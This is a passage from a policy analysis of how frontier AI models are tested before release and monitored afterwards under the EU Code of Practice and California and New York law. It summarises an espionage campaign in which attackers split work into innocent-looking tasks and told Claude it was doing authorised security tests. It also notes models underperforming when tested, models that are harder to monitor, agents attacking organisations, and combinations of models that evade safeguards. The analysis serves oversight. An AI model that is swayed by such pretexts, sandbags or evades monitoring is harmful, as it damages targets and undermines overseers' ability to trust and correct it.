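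Outside testers could correct a developer's choice of setups, but they usually depend on the developer for access and time. In April 2025, METR was unusually frank about the limits of its pre-release testing of OpenAI's o3. It had worked for a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and it expected more effort to produce better scores. The result was a lower bound both for this reason and because OpenAI's own testers could also have missed a better setup.

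Access improved that August with GPT-5. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about matters METR couldn't check. Reading the reasoning helps an evaluator notice when a model recognises that it is being tested or deliberately underperforms, which a score alone would not show. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before it was published.

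The frameworks do not guarantee this kind of access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation if the company decides a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Google's Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. METR's example framework goes further and would give outsiders access to the model's reasoning and to versions of it with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

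Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its Risk Reports, but it requires a full review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when a trust that helps govern the company asks for a review. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted report and have about 30 days to publish their comments.

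That arrangement helps reviewers find weak arguments. They could object, for example, that a conclusion about sabotage rests on tests in which the model had little access to the company's systems. But the policy gives them the report and no right to experiment with the model, so they might notice that a setup was left out without being able to test it. Evaluators who receive only the model can build any setup they have time for, but they don't know which ones the developer's customers use.

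### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some developers to publish safety frameworks. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but only developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new public report. The Act does not prescribe scaffolds, tools or budgets. A company can comply with a fairly general description of its methods.

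California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less. It may also help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, although both companies say they do so because the documents serve different purposes.

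The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's or user's control.

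The definition addresses systems that other companies build by excluding harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. If a customer's agent shuts down a power grid because of an ordinary programming error in its scaffold, the developer can argue that the exclusion applies, but it is unlikely to help if the model planned an attack and the scaffold merely carried out its commands. The test is closer to the component maker's defence in EU product law than to the Code's rule on testing, because it depends on what caused the harm, not on which integrations the developer knew about.

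New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 contained a more demanding test of foreseeability. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If a customer built a dangerous agent, much would have depended on the word "probable", because a developer may foresee that one customer in 10,000 will do something without thinking it probable that any particular customer will.

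Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with provisions modelled on California's, including a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's SB 53. Neither state requires developers to test the systems their customers build, but both will require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework, which it also wrote for the EU's Code, already uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material". The Code's own standard, however, is "reasonably foreseeable", and it has no minimum number of deaths or dollar value of damage.

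## What can monitoring after release add to testing before it?

Once a model is on the market, its provider can look at what customers have built instead of predicting it. The provider may find an integration that nobody tested, or learn that a familiar one behaves differently in real use than in tests. But it sometimes learns this only after harm has happened, and for many integrations it has little data to examine.

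### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "appropriate" post-market monitoring, mainly to find out whether a risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and/or effects.

Signatories must also take 11 example methods into account, though they don't have to use them all. Some involve collecting reports from people through feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels or rewards for finding flaws. Others involve searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for public traces of use. Signatories can also analyse their own logs in ways that protect privacy, or examine the model's reasoning that outsiders can't see.

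For the bank that connected a model to its payment software, logs might show that the model often receives a payment tool, and a forum might contain an engineer's question about turning off approvals. A feedback form would help only if somebody at the bank filled it in.

The Measure is strictest about a Signatory's own products, where it requires the Signatory to monitor the model. Anthropic therefore has to monitor Opus 5 in Claude Code, but it has more choice about how to monitor it in GitHub Copilot.

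Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. A Signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Measure's conditions, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators can then test setups the provider did not test, although they still have to guess what customers have built.

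### From a new integration to a new Model Report

Suppose the water company's engineer posts the valve-control software from the earlier example online, and 200 other utilities start using it. The process under the Code might go like this:

1. The Signatory finds the software while searching public repositories, and its logs show that many customers now give the model a tool for opening valves.
2. Its staff compare this with the Model Report, which assumed that no customer let the model control water supplies without human approval.
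3. They conclude that the model's integrations have changed materially and that the report's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Measure 7.6 then requires an update.
4. The Signatory carries out a full assessment, reusing whatever earlier work is still appropriate. Since it now knows about the valves, its tests should include a comparable setup where this is relevant to the risk.
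5. If the risk is unacceptable, the Signatory adds safeguards, restricts access or withdraws the model.
6. It records the changes in the report and gives the AI Office the new version, normally within five business days of approving it internally.

Monitoring therefore partly makes up for the narrow testing rule in Appendix 3.2, because the Signatory may later have to test an integration that it could ignore before release. But the Code sets no deadline for the first step, so the utilities may use the tool for months before the Signatory notices.

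### Incident reports from downstream companies

If a valve opens at the wrong time, the utility will probably notice before the model provider does. Measure 9.1 is meant to get that information to the provider. Signatories must consider the methods in Measure 3.5 and review sources such as police reports, news and incident databases. They must also tell customers, users and others about direct reporting channels, "if available", to make serious incidents easier to report.

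The Code can't require the utility to use such a channel, because the utility has not signed it. The Act's own rules on reporting incidents with high-risk systems are separate. A utility that fears bad publicity might keep quiet, or report a software fault without mentioning the model.

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a Signatory's first report to the AI Office, counted from when the Signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. If the valve fails on 1 March and the utility tells the Signatory on 20 March, a report on 22 March is on time.

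Incidents are also harder to investigate when a Signatory learns of them late. The Code's recital (j) warns that the relevant information may have been lost or overwritten by then. Signatories are therefore supposed to have ways of keeping records before an incident occurs.

According to Mondaq, Article 89(2) of the Act also lets downstream providers complain directly to the AI Office that a model provider has broken the rules, for instance on risk mitigation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for them.

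### What the AI Office has asked for

The Signatory Taskforce discussed monitoring at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's summary, the AI Office presented ways that analysing actual use can support monitoring under the Code and help assess systemic risk. The Commission published its own report on 3 August. The presentation suggests that the office expects usage data to inform risk assessment as well as complaint handling. It created no new duty, because Measure 3.5 already required monitoring. No report of a later meeting is known as of early December.

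The office's first formal requests for information also covered monitoring. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The later date, a Saturday, may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which is mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

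According to Euractiv, the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies and questions about safety only to some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers handle outside safety recommendations and monitor use after release. The Commission named no recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

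The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their answers, according to ECO. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The last question matters for Measure 3.5 because a provider can learn little from a model's hidden reasoning if that reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing.

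Virkkunen told reporters that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, she said, and companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. These incidents happened in the companies' own tests, where they should have had far better records than of customers' products.

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. Customers' agents do not raise this problem, because they run on models already for sale.

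In November, Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said investigations could follow, though some headlines in October had already called the requests an investigation. No fine or order to restrict a model is known so far. If the Commission decides to evaluate a model itself, detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, cover the technical access it can demand and the independent experts it can appoint.

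In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three advocacy groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. This dependence is a particular weakness of monitoring, because an outside evaluator can repeat a benchmark, but only the provider and its business partners have most of the usage data.

### Studying use without reading every conversation

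A provider that wants to know how people use its model could have staff read conversations, but few customers would accept that. Anthropic described an alternative in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024), a study of one million conversations on Claude.ai:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
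3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details.
4. The software removes groups that are too small, since a summary of a few people's conversations could identify them.
5. Analysts see the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

The most common subject was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations. To check the method, the researchers ran it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, but the pattern was visible when they were viewed together.

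The fourth step protects privacy but hides the rare uses that a safety team may care about most. If only one company connects the model to a water supply, its conversations may form a group too small to keep.

A later study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked more directly at how customers set up agents. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. For agents that other developers built through Anthropic's programming interface, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These tool-call figures are approximate because they rely on Claude's judgements.

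Results like these help providers choose reference setups. They suggest that a provider should test a coding agent without the approval step, because experienced users often switch it off. Even a small percentage needs attention, because 0.8% of 10 million tool calls is 80,000 irreversible actions. However, Anthropic had to judge these tool calls one at a time, because it couldn't reliably link a developer's separate requests into a complete task.

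### The espionage campaign of 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code that did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. They divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent and told Claude that it was helping with authorised security tests.

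Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts and informed affected organisations. By the time it stepped in, the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November but gave no clear start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign had been running. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical evidence they needed to check its claims.

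Monitoring showed that a real group had built such a scaffold, that the group's false story had worked on the model, and how little human work the attacks needed. It also showed a weakness in the attackers' system, which was that Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. These facts would have been hard to establish in a laboratory, and a provider can include them in the risk scenarios for its next model.

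The type of attack was not a complete surprise, though. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Both attacks relied on Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product and one of the easiest integrations for it to test and monitor, yet Anthropic found the espionage campaign only after some break-ins had succeeded. If the group had run a model with public parameters on its own computers, the model's developer might never have found out.

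### Where the provider can't see

Access to data varies widely from one integration to another:

| Situation | What the provider can usually see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published parameters | Download counts and public traces, such as forum posts | Nearly everything people do on their own machines |
| Model hosted by a cloud company | Whatever the cloud company shares | Customers' prompts, tools and results |
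| Provider's own service, no data retention | Each request as it arrives | Patterns that emerge over days or weeks |
| Models from several providers | Its own model's share of the work | The complete task |

The gap is largest when a model's parameters are public. The provider can still follow discussions and study the model with outside researchers, but it can't collect logs from other people's computers. Under Measure 3.5, a provider can give outside evaluators access to a model by publishing its parameters. Doing so may help outsiders learn more about the model's capabilities, but leave the provider knowing less about how people use it.

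A cloud company can monitor the model itself, as Microsoft does when it screens fine-tuning jobs. But the model provider must still assess systemic risk, and the cloud company may have promised its customers not to share their data. The two companies could agree to exchange totals, such as how many customers give a model access to payments, though the Code doesn't require this.

Without data retention, a filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the provider can't check earlier requests when a new kind of attack becomes known. Anthropic reduces this gap by requiring retention by default for Claude Fable 5.2, though some large customers can obtain an exemption, and their agents may have access to especially sensitive systems.

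The last gap exists even if every provider keeps complete logs. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to find a flaw in a network, another's to write a convincing email and a public model to combine the results. The first company sees ordinary security work, and the second sees ordinary office work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model and the harmful parts to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, and the pair succeeded far more often than either alone. Providers could compare suspicious accounts, but Measure 3.5 doesn't require them to, and sharing customers' data raises privacy and legal problems.

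Complete data would not make detection easy either. In the earlier example, agents attempted something harmful in 100 of 10 million tasks a month. If a detector catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other tasks, it produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Investigators would have to look at thousands of innocent customers' tasks to find the 90 real cases, or rely on another automated check that might discard some of those 90.

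### Does monitoring justify less testing?

Providers have a reasonable case for moving some effort from testing to monitoring. A pre-release team has about a month and has to guess at its customers' tools, whereas real use includes all of them. If a harm is small, visible and easy to reverse, it may make sense to accept some mistakes and correct them quickly. A simple way to compare harms is:

damage before a fix = damage per day × (days to notice + days to fix)

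Suppose customer-service agents at many shops start refunding too much, and the shops together lose €20,000 a day. If the provider notices after 10 days and fixes the model in two more, the shops lose €240,000, some of which they may recover. An extra month of testing for this one mistake might not be worthwhile.

The formula is less useful when one event can do most of the damage. If an agent shuts down a hospital's systems on its first day, a quick response protects other hospitals but doesn't help the patients in that one. Nor can a quick response undo the publication of a stolen database or help already given with a biological weapon. Preventing the first case of such harms requires safeguards that work beforehand, though monitoring can limit repeats.

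The value of monitoring also depends on how much the provider can see of the model's use. A provider would be inconsistent if it tested less because it expected monitoring to catch problems, but sold the model through channels that return no data. It could reasonably do less advance testing for minor failures in its own chatbot, where it has logs and can change the model within hours. It has a much weaker case for reducing advance testing of an agent that runs on another company's servers and has access to critical infrastructure.

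The Code requires a Signatory to do both a full assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, and the minimums in Appendix 3.2 contain no exception for a provider with good logs. A Signatory can, however, combine the two. Measure 5.1 suggests releasing a model to vetted users first and "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". This limits how many people a mistake can affect while the provider learns how people use the model.

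A small first group may still be too small to reveal rare problems. Suppose a model causes one serious incident for every 10,000 customers per month. With 100 customers in the first month, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%

If the provider then opens the model to 100,000 customers, it should expect about 10 such incidents in the next month. The trial would probably have revealed a fault that affected one customer in 20, but the provider still needs tests aimed at rare and severe failures. If it plans to publish the parameters afterwards, it should run those tests during the trial, while it can still withdraw the model.
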